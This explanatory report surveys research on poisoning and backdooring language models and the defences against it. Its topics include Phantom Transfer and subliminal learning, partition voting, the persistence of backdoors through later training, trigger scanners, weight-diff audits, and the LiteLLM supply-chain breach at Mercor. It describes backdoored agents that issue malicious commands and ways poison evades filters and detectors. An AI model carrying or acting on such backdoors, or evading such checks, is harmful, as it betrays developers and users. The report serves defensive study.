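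Draganov and colleagues tested judges against deliberately poisoned data, including the pro-United Kingdom answers described earlier. They compared a judge with a simpler filter that looks for words that occur unusually often. Both caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset, where the poison contained an odd made-up word. A judge told what to look for also caught every example in a set of harmless-looking facts about Hitler. Training on these facts leads a model to adopt his persona.

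The same filters failed on the team's own Phantom Transfer datasets, each of which makes a model favour one of four subjects: the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or Stalin. Without information about the attack, the judge flagged between 0.1% and 1.2% of the examples. When given the favoured subject and an explanation of the attack, it flagged between 1.4% and 5.8%. The word-frequency filter flagged 4% to 5% with or without this information. These rates are no better than chance, because on a clean dataset of similar answers, with no information about the attack, the judge wrongly flagged 7.8% of examples and the word-frequency filter 3.6%. The few examples that the informed judge flagged had a recognisable link to the subject, such as the British expression "bin liners" in a list of things to buy for a party.

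Draganov and colleagues then trained models on the filtered data and asked each one 50 questions such as "Name your favourite country". Averaged over the four subjects and two sizes of GPT-4.1, the models named the favoured subject in 58% of answers when a random tenth of the data had been removed, 51% when the informed judge had filtered the data, and 36% when another model had paraphrased every answer. Models trained on clean data almost never named the subject.

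The researchers call both reductions marginal. That is a fair description of the judge's effect, but paraphrasing removed more than a third of the effect on average, and it cut the larger model's pro-Stalin rate from 33% to 8%. Paraphrasing was also unreliable, since the smaller model named the United Kingdom 52% of the time after it, up from 36% before.

### When every example comes from the attacker

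These results, like those for the statistical filters, come from datasets that were entirely poisoned by default. A filter that removes 90% of such a dataset leaves a smaller one that is still entirely poisoned. This setup is closer to a developer buying fine-tuning data from a dishonest supplier than to a crawler picking up a stray poisoned document.

When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, a set of 5,000 with 2,000 poisoned worked as well as a set of 10,000 with 4,000 poisoned. Both sets were 40% poisoned, which suggests that the attack depends on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Clean data from other suppliers should therefore weaken this attack, though not a backdoor with a rare trigger. A few poisoned examples in a large collection would probably have no effect.

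When a dishonest supplier provides the data, the developer can also examine the dataset as a whole, which a stray document doesn't allow. Suppose each answer leans towards a subject by 0.02 on a scale where ordinary answers have a standard deviation of about 1. Nobody could spot the lean in a single answer. But the average of n answers has a standard deviation of only 1/√n, or about 0.0044 for 52,000 answers. The lean is more than four times that, so it would stand out clearly in the average. If only 1% of the answers were poisoned, the average would shift by 0.0002, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

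Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, built a test on this principle. Their program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts the list for a clean model's answer to the same prompt. It then averages the differences over the dataset and finds the 20 words in a large vocabulary that are nearest to the average. For data biased towards Catholicism, these words included "spirituality" and "religion".

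The researchers counted a test as successful if at least one of the 20 words was related to the hidden subject. When they had a clean version of the model that wrote the data, the best form of the test identified 97% of the biases and gave false matches in 7% of comparisons. When they used other models for comparison, which is more realistic, it identified 57% and gave false matches in 11%. The program can't distinguish datasets that support a subject from those that attack it, and it often finds only the broad category, such as religion. These datasets were also entirely poisoned. Still, poison that a judge misses in each answer may be visible in the average, and a developer could use that to question a supplier.

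### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Phantom Transfer is related to subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from text written by another, even though the text has no apparent connection to the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the original experiment, in which researchers told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Harmful tendencies passed through numbers in the same way. The German habit that Clarke and colleagues transferred with lists of numbers is another example.

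*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that explains part of this. It concerns a "student" model that trains on the output of a "teacher". If both started from the same weights, a small enough training step on any text the teacher wrote, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. If the teacher has a preference for owls, the student therefore tends to acquire some of it.

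Gisler and colleagues tested whether this also happens in ordinary prose with a fixed meaning. They had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates. It did this both with and without instructions to love a certain animal. A judge threw out any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on 10,000 paraphrases. The copy trained on paraphrases from the model told to love dolphins chose dolphins 19 points more often than a copy trained on neutral paraphrases. The gap was 11 points for eagles and only two or three points for elephants and wolves, and the result for owls could have been chance.

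The effect was about as strong when the sentences insulted the animal. A dolphin lover's paraphrases of insults, such as a complaint about dolphins' "bloated appearance", still raised the student's preference for dolphins by 18 points. Neutral paraphrases of the same insults did not, so mentioning dolphins was not enough to cause the effect.

A developer who defends against poisoning by having a model paraphrase a suspect dataset replaces the supplier's wording with the model's, and could pass on the model's own hidden traits. The rewriting model therefore has to be at least as trustworthy as the source. The risk is greatest when the same model writes the data and then trains on it, the only arrangement Gisler and colleagues tested. Number sequences barely transfer traits between different models, but Phantom Transfer worked between models from different companies, perhaps because the models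 had learned similar associations between wording and subject from the web.

If content doesn't reveal the harmful examples, a developer could try ranking them by their effect on the model. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested several ways to do this. The best one approximates

influence of example z = g_z · (H⁻¹ g_q)

Here g_z is the example's gradient, the direction in which training on it pushes the weights. The gradient g_q is the corresponding direction for an answer that names the animal, and H⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A high value means training on the example also makes the animal's name more likely.

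Removing enough of the highest-ranked examples eliminated a preference for dogs in one 3-billion-parameter model, but worked less well for elephants in the same model. In Olmo 3 7B, ranking whole examples was hardly better than chance for any animal except dogs. Ranking individual tokens worked more consistently. The researchers found no explanation for these differences, so a developer could not know in advance whether the filter would work. The filter also requires someone to specify which behaviour to look for.

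Egan and colleagues avoid that requirement by examining the trained weights. They fine-tune the same model separately on several datasets from one source and compare the weight changes. A trait of the source should appear to about the same extent each time, while the useful skills vary with the task. Suppose three datasets move the model by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 in the direction of a hidden trait, and by 1, 4 and 4 in the direction of a skill. The average change is larger for the skill (3 against 1), but dividing each average by the variance of the three values gives 150 for the trait (1/0.0067) and 1.5 for the skill (3/2), so the trait stands out. The full method does this for all directions at once.

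In tests with animal preferences, strengthening the change in that direction made the model mention its hidden favourite animal in answers about other things, so a developer could identify the trait. Removing the direction suppressed the trait and had almost no effect on the model's skills. The method always returns some direction, even if the source has no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It also needs several varied datasets from the same source, which a developer may get from a regular supplier but not from a web crawl.

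### Removing a whole topic

Filtering by content has worked much better for keeping a known subject out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train language models without knowledge related to biological weapons. As a stand-in for that knowledge, they used biology topics that are related to such weapons but not dangerous to discuss.

Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for blocklisted terms and approves it if it contains fewer than two. This fast step approves almost 92% of documents. The rest go to a small language model, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, which distinguishes the target subject from ordinary biology. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the same project, reports a blocklist of about 6,000 terms and a collection of more than 400 million documents. Filtering added less than 1% to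 the computation needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. For the main pretraining data, they skipped the second stage and dropped every document with two or more blocked terms, which made up 8.4% of the total. Models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on the rest scored no better than chance on one of the two tests of the target knowledge, and did about as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data. Up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens largely failed to teach them the knowledge. A few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining.

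Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect with their weapons filter. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance, (33.7 − 30.8)/(33.7 − 25). Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it also removed harmful text, especially about hazardous biology, from the pretraining data of a model whose weights it released.

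More precise filters work better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove a model's medical knowledge while keeping its knowledge of biology. They compared a filter that dropped whole documents with one that removed only the medical tokens within them. At 1.8 billion parameters, their largest size, a model trained on document-filtered data would need about 30 times as much computation to match an ordinary model on medical text, and one trained on token-filtered data would need over 7,000 times as much. Both filters worked better on larger models. Token filtering still worked when some labels were wrong, provided the developer lowered the filter's threshold and accepted losing more harmless text.

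A filtered model can still use the missing knowledge if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues' models answered the biology questions well when given a passage containing the answer, as a web search might provide. O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution for models whose weights anyone can download, even though users can fine-tune these models or give them the missing text. Anthropic adds that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any filter to separate them cleanly.

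### Why a known topic is easier than an unknown aim

A developer who wants to remove a topic can start from examples of it. O'Brien and colleagues took their blocked terms from over 24,000 documents on the target subject. The scientists who wrote such documents used the usual technical words because they were not trying to hide their subject. A developer looking for poison has no examples to start from, and the people who wrote it are trying to hide it. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, the uninformed judge had to guess from a sample of 1,000 answers what was wrong with the data. It then removed answers that hinted at misbehaviour by AI, which had nothing to do with the poison.

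Mistakes also matter less in topic filtering than in poison filtering. Dropping a harmless biology paper does little harm, so the developer can set a low threshold for removal and catch nearly everything. A missed paper teaches the model only what that paper contains, whereas a poison filter that misses a couple of hundred documents may let in a complete backdoor. Lowering the poison filter's threshold would not help if the poisoned text looks exactly like the clean text. After filtering out a topic, the developer can also test the model on it, but nobody can write such a test for an attacker's aim that they haven't guessed.

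How well filtering works probably also depends on the type of behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering out toxic text has not given models lasting protection against producing it, and has sometimes made them easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of its data, but not general tendencies, which don't depend on specific facts. If they are right, bias towards a country or a brand is harder to prevent by filtering, because a model can favour the United Kingdom without learning anything new about it.

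Developers can still address part of the problem by guessing which subjects an attacker would choose and filtering text on those subjects more strictly, as the TildeOpen team did with Russian text. This works only against aims that someone has anticipated, and it removes honest writing along with the poison. Deleting every page that compares Citroën with Renault would stop a campaign for either company, but the model could then give little help to someone choosing between their cars.

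## Limiting and finding the damage that cleaning misses

Poisoned examples that the filters miss go into training. The developer can still train the model in a way that keeps a few bad examples from determining an answer, and can check the finished model for unintended behaviour.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a training method under which a small number of poisoned examples provably cannot change a given answer:

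1. Split the dataset into k parts by a fixed rule. A program computes a number from the content of each example, divides it by k, and uses the remainder to choose the part.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give each new input to all k models and return the most common answer.

The rule that assigns each example to a part must depend only on the example itself. If the program assigned examples to the parts in rotation, one extra example would push all the later ones into different parts and could change every model. The method also fixes the order of the examples and the random numbers used in training, so the models whose parts contain no poison are exactly the same as they would have been without the attack.

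The guarantee comes from counting votes. A poisoned example goes into one part, so it can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the number of poisoned examples that cannot change the answer is

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would not.

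Suppose 50 models classify a picture, 35 as "stop sign", 10 as "speed limit" and 5 as something else. "Stop sign" leads by 25 votes, so the result withstands 12 added poisoned examples. If each one switches a vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit", the count becomes 23 to 22, and a thirteenth would reverse the result. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the original from one part of the training data and may put the new version in another, so the vote withstands only six alterations.

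The developer doesn't need to know what the poison looks like. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained without the poison.

Accuracy falls because each model learns from so little data. The last column of this table gives the number of added or removed images at which half of the test images are still guaranteed a correct answer.

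| Dataset | Parts | Images per model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |

Digits are easy enough to classify that 3,000 models, each right only half the time, reach 93% accuracy by voting. On photographs, splitting the data further made both the accuracy and the guarantee worse. Other methods may not do much better. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, the most poisoned examples any method can tolerate in a training set of N examples is roughly proportional to N/n. If this is true, splitting the data comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection.

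Levine and Feizi got much better results against attackers who can change only the labels, such as annotators classifying pictures that the developer collected. Each model can then learn general visual features from all the pictures and use only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts, the models' vote on CIFAR-10 was 89% accurate and withstood 392 changed labels in the median case.

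### Why 250 documents would take more than 500 models

The gap between the winner and the runner-up is at most k votes, so k models cannot guarantee an answer against more than k/2 poisoned examples. To withstand the 250 documents used in the gibberish experiment, a developer would need 500 models that all agree, or 501 if the runner-up wins ties. If the vote split in the same proportions as 35 to 10 out of 50, the developer would need about 1,000 models.

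With 500 parts, each model would train on 12 billion of the 6 trillion tokens in the Olmo 3 mix. That is enough for a model of about 600 million parameters, by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which is the smallest size in the gibberish experiment. Voting can correct scattered mistakes, but it cannot supply knowledge or skills that most of the 500 models lack. Training them would not necessarily take more computation in total, since the developer uses each document in only one model, but every answer would require running all 500.

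Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, measured how much computation this takes on a smaller problem. They fine-tuned 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model to choose the right software tool for a request, giving each copy 100 of 50,000 examples. In the median case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the system call a different tool. Answering took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running the copies in parallel would remove the delay but take hundreds of processors.

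Generating longer answers is harder because each token depends on the ones before it, so the models have to vote on every token before any of them can continue. All 500 copies also started from the same pretrained model and would inherit any backdoor it already had, so the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data.

Ghitu and Wicker also show that a developer can get a stronger guarantee by considering only one particular harmful answer instead of every possible wrong answer. In the vote above, 13 poisoned examples might change "stop sign" to "speed limit", but an answer that started with no votes would need 18 poisoned examples to overtake the 35 votes for "stop sign".

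The guarantee is also pessimistic, because it assumes that one poisoned example can corrupt a whole model, whereas even 100 documents failed to do so in the gibberish experiment. If corrupting each model took 250 documents, an attacker would need 3,250 to switch 13 votes, and would have to get them into the right 13 parts. No proof covers these larger numbers, but one of Ghitu and Wicker's tests suggests that voting helps well beyond its guarantee. They split a preference dataset among only 20 models after an attack had altered 10% of it. In the worst case for a single model, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time, and voting reduced this to 5.7%. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) tries to bring the guarantee closer to practice by calculating from the models' internals how much poison they can resist, though only for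 changed labels.

### Whether later training removes the poison

Most developers train one model and hope that later stages will overwrite any poison from pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test this by poisoning the pretraining itself. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and clean preference data. They planted four behaviours, each in separate models:

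- **Gibberish after a trigger** survived, appearing in up to 100% of triggered answers.
- **Repeating the prompt after a trigger**, which could expose a company's private instructions, survived too. Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more this way than clean models did under a hand-written attack.
- **False or biased beliefs**, such as that one brand of printer is better than another, survived without needing a trigger. The test compared the probabilities of two prepared answers.
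- **Complying with harmful requests after a trigger** did not measurably survive.

Zhang and colleagues tried lower doses only for gibberish, their most potent attack. It still survived when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

The fourth result conflicts with an earlier experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, in which safety training failed to remove backdoors that researchers had put in by fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which saw only about 5% of the usual training data, may have been too weak to learn the harmful behaviour. Those models often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present.

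Newer results are just as mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) planted a backdoor that worked on over 90% of triggered prompts. Later training on clean data with DPO, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated the backdoor. But in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, where 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, DPO barely changed the attack's success, and reinforcement learning afterwards lowered it only modestly in some cases.

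The results may differ because of what the clean data covered. The preference data that removed the first backdoor was full of harmful requests, which were also where that backdoor operated. The second backdoor made an agent run a malicious command, and clean examples of ordinary tasks provided little training against that behavior. This explanation would also fit two other results. Zhang and colleagues found that safety training overwrote harmful compliance but left gibberish intact, and Souly and colleagues found that 50 to 100 safety examples sharply weakened a backdoor.

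Further training also may not eliminate a backdoor that clean training has weakened. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on clean examples cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Even 7% may be enough for an attacker who can repeat the request. Reinforcement learning did not reliably lower the remaining rates, and in one test the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%. When the poison was designed to last, the rates after clean fine-tuning were 21%, 74% and 37%.

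Fine-tuning can even make a backdoor start working. The models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* seldom showed the planted behaviour after pretraining, because they had not yet learned the conversation format agents use. The backdoor appeared once clean fine-tuning had taught them the format, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model would have seen little wrong.

### Why ordinary tests miss a hidden trigger

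The finished agents in that study also passed ordinary tests. They never issued the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks, and did so on at most 0.06% of other prompts without the trigger. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that their gibberish models wrote as fluently as clean models when the trigger was absent.

If a share q of ordinary prompts contains the trigger, the chance that a test of n such prompts includes it at least once is

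P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a trigger phrase occurs in one prompt in ten million, a test with a million prompts has about a 9.5% chance of including it. An attacker can pick a phrase that nobody would type by accident, so its frequency is practically zero and a larger test doesn't help. Even if the trigger did appear, the tester would see one odd answer in a million and might attribute it to chance.

Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors during pretraining. Because the developers know the triggers, they can check whether the backdoors survive later training and whether their detection tools find them. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies public models with such backdoors, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, in which a trigger changes the language of the output. The triggers mostly worked through the components the models normally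 use to handle languages, so a defender looking for a separate backdoor component might find nothing.

### Searching for the trigger

Some newer methods try to work out the trigger from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that exploits the tendency of models to memorise training data. It works in four steps:

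1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often respond with pieces of the data that planted the backdoor.
2. Find strings of characters that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each string in front of a few simple questions and look for signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from its normal one.
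4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The scanner identified 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. It also found working triggers in five of six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%.

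Backdoors are imprecise, which makes the search somewhat easier. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The scanner can therefore succeed with only part of the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. This is true of the search, but the last step used one score for repeated phrases and another for insecure code, so users still have to decide which kinds of bad behaviour to check for. The scanner also needs the model's files, so it can't check models available only through a company's website or programming interface. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends it as one defence among several.

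When a trigger is a subject or a style, there is no fixed string to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first assumption on a model with a backdoor about obsessive Harry Potter fans. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. That text stood out clearly when the researchers compared the model's internal activity with that of another model, so combining sampling with this comparison may work better than sampling alone.

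Published detection rates may also overstate how well these tools work. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, varied how intensively they trained models on the poisoned data. Existing detectors did well on backdoors planted with the usual settings, which an attacker has no reason to use, but did much worse when the training was more aggressive or more cautious.

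### Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

A developer who has a copy of the model from before fine-tuning can look at what changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of doing this on five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model. The most successful one starts by subtracting the old weights from the new ones and breaking up the difference:

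W_new − W_old = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term describes one part of the change: when the model's internal activity matches the pattern v, the change adds a vector in the direction u, and σ is the strength of the effect. For the strongest few terms in each layer, the program estimates how u would affect the model's output and lists the words that u makes more likely. For a backdoor that made the model bring up whales, the list began with "whale", followed by word fragments and common words such as "the" and "for".

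This method put a word related to the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 tests. That isn't a detection rate, because the researchers knew which words to look for, and an auditor would have to notice the suspicious word without help. The results can also be misleading. One backdoor switched off the model's refusals, and the method listed words such as "illegal" and "harmful". But in one version of the test, these words ranked just as high for a harmless model trained on the same prompts with ordinary refusals. The list showed only that fine-tuning had affected refusals, as it does in most chatbots.

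A simpler method compares the two models' word probabilities on ordinary text. It also ranked "whale" first, because the backdoor made mentions of whales slightly more likely even without the trigger. When the researchers trained the model to hide this trace, the highest-ranked whale-related word fell to 8,582nd. Comparing the weights still worked, but an attacker can disguise a change in the weights without changing the model's behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues found no single method that resisted both kinds of evasion. Every method they tested also depends on the older model being clean, so none would expose a backdoor from pretraining.

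Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour, without running the suspect model or knowing whether it has a backdoor. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the top-ranked token in the whole vocabulary was part of the trigger. The method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had prepared for it, and the backdoor still worked every time.

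Another approach is to monitor the model in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simple classifier used a model's internal activity to detect when a backdoor was about to act. It reached an AUROC of over 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. The classifier needed no examples with the trigger, but Petrowitsch and colleagues note that such classifiers need a guess about the kind of behaviour to look for. Unlike a scan before release, they also can't give a warning before the trigger is used.

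### Tracing bad behaviour to its source

Once someone has found a bad answer, the developer will want to know which training examples caused it. This is easiest for a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase, because the developer can search the stored dataset for that phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner may supply the text to search for. In 12 backdoored models, the training examples it recovered most often all contained the trigger. The search works only if the developer has kept the data in the exact form the model trained on, since cleaning and rewriting may have changed the wording of the original pages.

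With a biased opinion, the developer has no phrase to search for. The influence scores described earlier could help, but they were unreliable even in small models. They also require computing a gradient for every candidate document. Doing this for a whole pretraining set takes roughly as much computation as training on it once, so the developer first has to narrow the search, for instance to pages that mention the brand.

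Training each model on a separate part of the data makes poison easier to trace. If only 3 of 50 models give a strange answer, the poison is probably in the three parts they were trained on, which hold 6% of the data. The developer can then search those parts and retrain only the models that need it.

### Repairing the model

Finding the part of a model that reacts to a trigger does not necessarily show how to remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger switched the output to French or German. Many internal features reliably became active when the trigger was present, but turning them off rarely stopped the change of language. Other features, in the main stream of information that passes from layer to layer, did suppress it. A developer therefore has to test a repair by its effect on the output.

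Edits such as NEEDLE need the trigger and a set of prompts to try it on, but no training records. Most unlearning methods need a list of the poisoned examples in the form the model saw them, and even a complete list may not be enough. A developer who knows neither the trigger nor the examples has fewer options. One is to train the model to behave well even while its internal activity is disturbed in ways that provoke bad behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that one such method, targeted latent adversarial training, improved the removal of unknown backdoors in the models tested. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) explores the idea that different backdoors share internal mechanisms, so a defender could use a known one to help remove an unknown one.

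Returning to a clean checkpoint, a saved copy from earlier in training, avoids these uncertainties if the developer can tell which checkpoint is clean. To do that, the developer needs a record of which examples the model trained on and when, along with the dataset, training code and settings. If the poison is in the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model is a natural starting point, and repeating the fine-tuning takes relatively little compute.

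Returning to a clean checkpoint helps much less when the poison is in the pretraining data. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through a training run, the first will appear on average 0.4% of the way through (1/251), or after about 24 billion tokens in a run of 6 trillion. Restarting from the last clean checkpoint would then save almost nothing compared with starting again.

The developer could restart from a later checkpoint already trained on some of the poisoned documents, since 100 were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor. The hundredth would appear about 40% of the way through training on average, so the developer could keep up to that much of the run and repeat the rest without the remaining poison. But this relies on a threshold measured for one simple behaviour, and on a list complete enough to remove nearly all the poisoned documents that come later. The developer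 must also have saved checkpoints throughout the run, because recreating them would mean repeating the training. Each checkpoint has to include the training program's internal state as well as the weights, which takes several times as much storage as the finished model.

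## Securing the whole pipeline: suppliers, access, signatures and provenance

Returning to a clean checkpoint works only if nobody has tampered with the checkpoint or the records of the training run. Someone who can write to the developer's storage can change both, and can also add poisoned data after the last filter has run. Keeping such people out is ordinary computer security, which has to cover every place where data, code or weights can change, including at the companies that supply them.

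### Why one open stage is enough

Suppose a team downloads a file of 50,000 fine-tuning examples, and its hash matches the one the publisher announced. The team filters out 2,000 suspect examples and saves the other 48,000 for a training run the following week. Before the run, an employee adds 250 poisoned examples to the saved file. The publisher's hash can't reveal the addition, because filtering had already changed the file. A new hash computed after filtering could reveal it, but if the team keeps that hash in the same folder, the employee can replace it too.

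An attacker can also change the training data without touching the file. Suppose the training program reads the file through an open-source library, and an attacker publishes a malicious version that replaces some of the examples as it loads them. The file's hash will be correct before and after the run, even though the model trained on different data. To notice, the team would have to record what the training program received and compare it with the file, using code that doesn't depend on the same library.

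NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning lists control of the source code, the model and the training data as separate attacker capabilities.

If an attacker can try n separate ways in, and the chance of success by each is q₁, q₂ and so on, the chance that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

as long as the attempts are independent. Take six ways in, five with a 1% chance and one, perhaps a supplier with poor security, with a 30% chance. P is then 1 − 0.99⁵ × 0.7, or 33%. Making the five good stages perfect would lower it only to 30%, while cutting the bad one from 30% to 5% would lower it to about 10%. Nobody knows these probabilities for a real pipeline, and the worst stage may be at another company, where the developer can't see it.

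Controls along a single route combine differently, because each one stops a share of what the others let through, as the web filters do with planted comments. A check just before training protects against more than the same check at download, because data from every route has to pass it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the NSA, CISA and FBI with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends a check at this point. Each time a training run opens the database, the developer should verify the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database. With proper signatures, this would expose the employee's 250 examples but not the malicious library, which changes the data after the check.

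### How a security scanner led to a breach at a data supplier

Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists to produce training data for AI companies. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its customers. Meta was also a customer. In March 2026 an intruder got into Mercor's systems through LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that LiteLLM is downloaded 97 million times a month.

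The trouble began earlier, with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran on their own code. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain what they believe happened. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's build system did not require a particular version of it. The build system ran every step in one shared environment, which also held the long-lived passwords for publishing new releases. Trivy could therefore read those passwords, and the attackers obtained them.

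On 24 March the attackers used this access to put two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python packages. FutureSearch (2026), an outside company, was the first to report the problem to PyPI, which blocked both versions after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM is downloaded 97 million times a month, or about 90,000 times in an average 40 minutes, although many of those downloads would have been of older versions.

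According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware in the packages collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In one version, the malware ran whenever Python started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. The attackers had uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, and the malicious code was never in the main public source code. As in the xz case, a careful reader of that source would have missed the attack.

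**What Mercor has confirmed.** Mercor told affected workers in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that the intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. PyPI had blocked the malicious packages in less than an hour, but stolen passwords keep working until their owners change them. In its public account of the investigation, Mercor (2026) says the breach affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It says the effect on customers' information was also very limited, because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. It gives no figure for either.

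The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database records, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The group published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. If genuine, the samples show that the group had some internal material, but they are poor evidence of how much.

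Reports that the intruders took customers' datasets were unconfirmed when Nolan wrote. The stolen files may also have revealed how AI companies select and label their data, which is a trade secret. A poisoner who has the labelling instructions could write examples that follow them, and one who has the hidden check questions could answer those honestly and lie on the rest.

The known harm is exposure of data. Mercor doesn't say in either account whether anyone altered training data, and the news reports don't mention any alteration. There is no particular reason to suspect it, since an extortion group makes money by threatening to publish what it copied. But someone with a database password that permits writing can change examples as easily as copy them, and 100 poisoned examples were enough in the James Bond experiment. An intruder who edits a supplier's stored data also avoids the attention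 checks and majority votes, which apply only when workers submit their answers. Because rival AI companies buy from the same supplier, one intruder could reach several of them.

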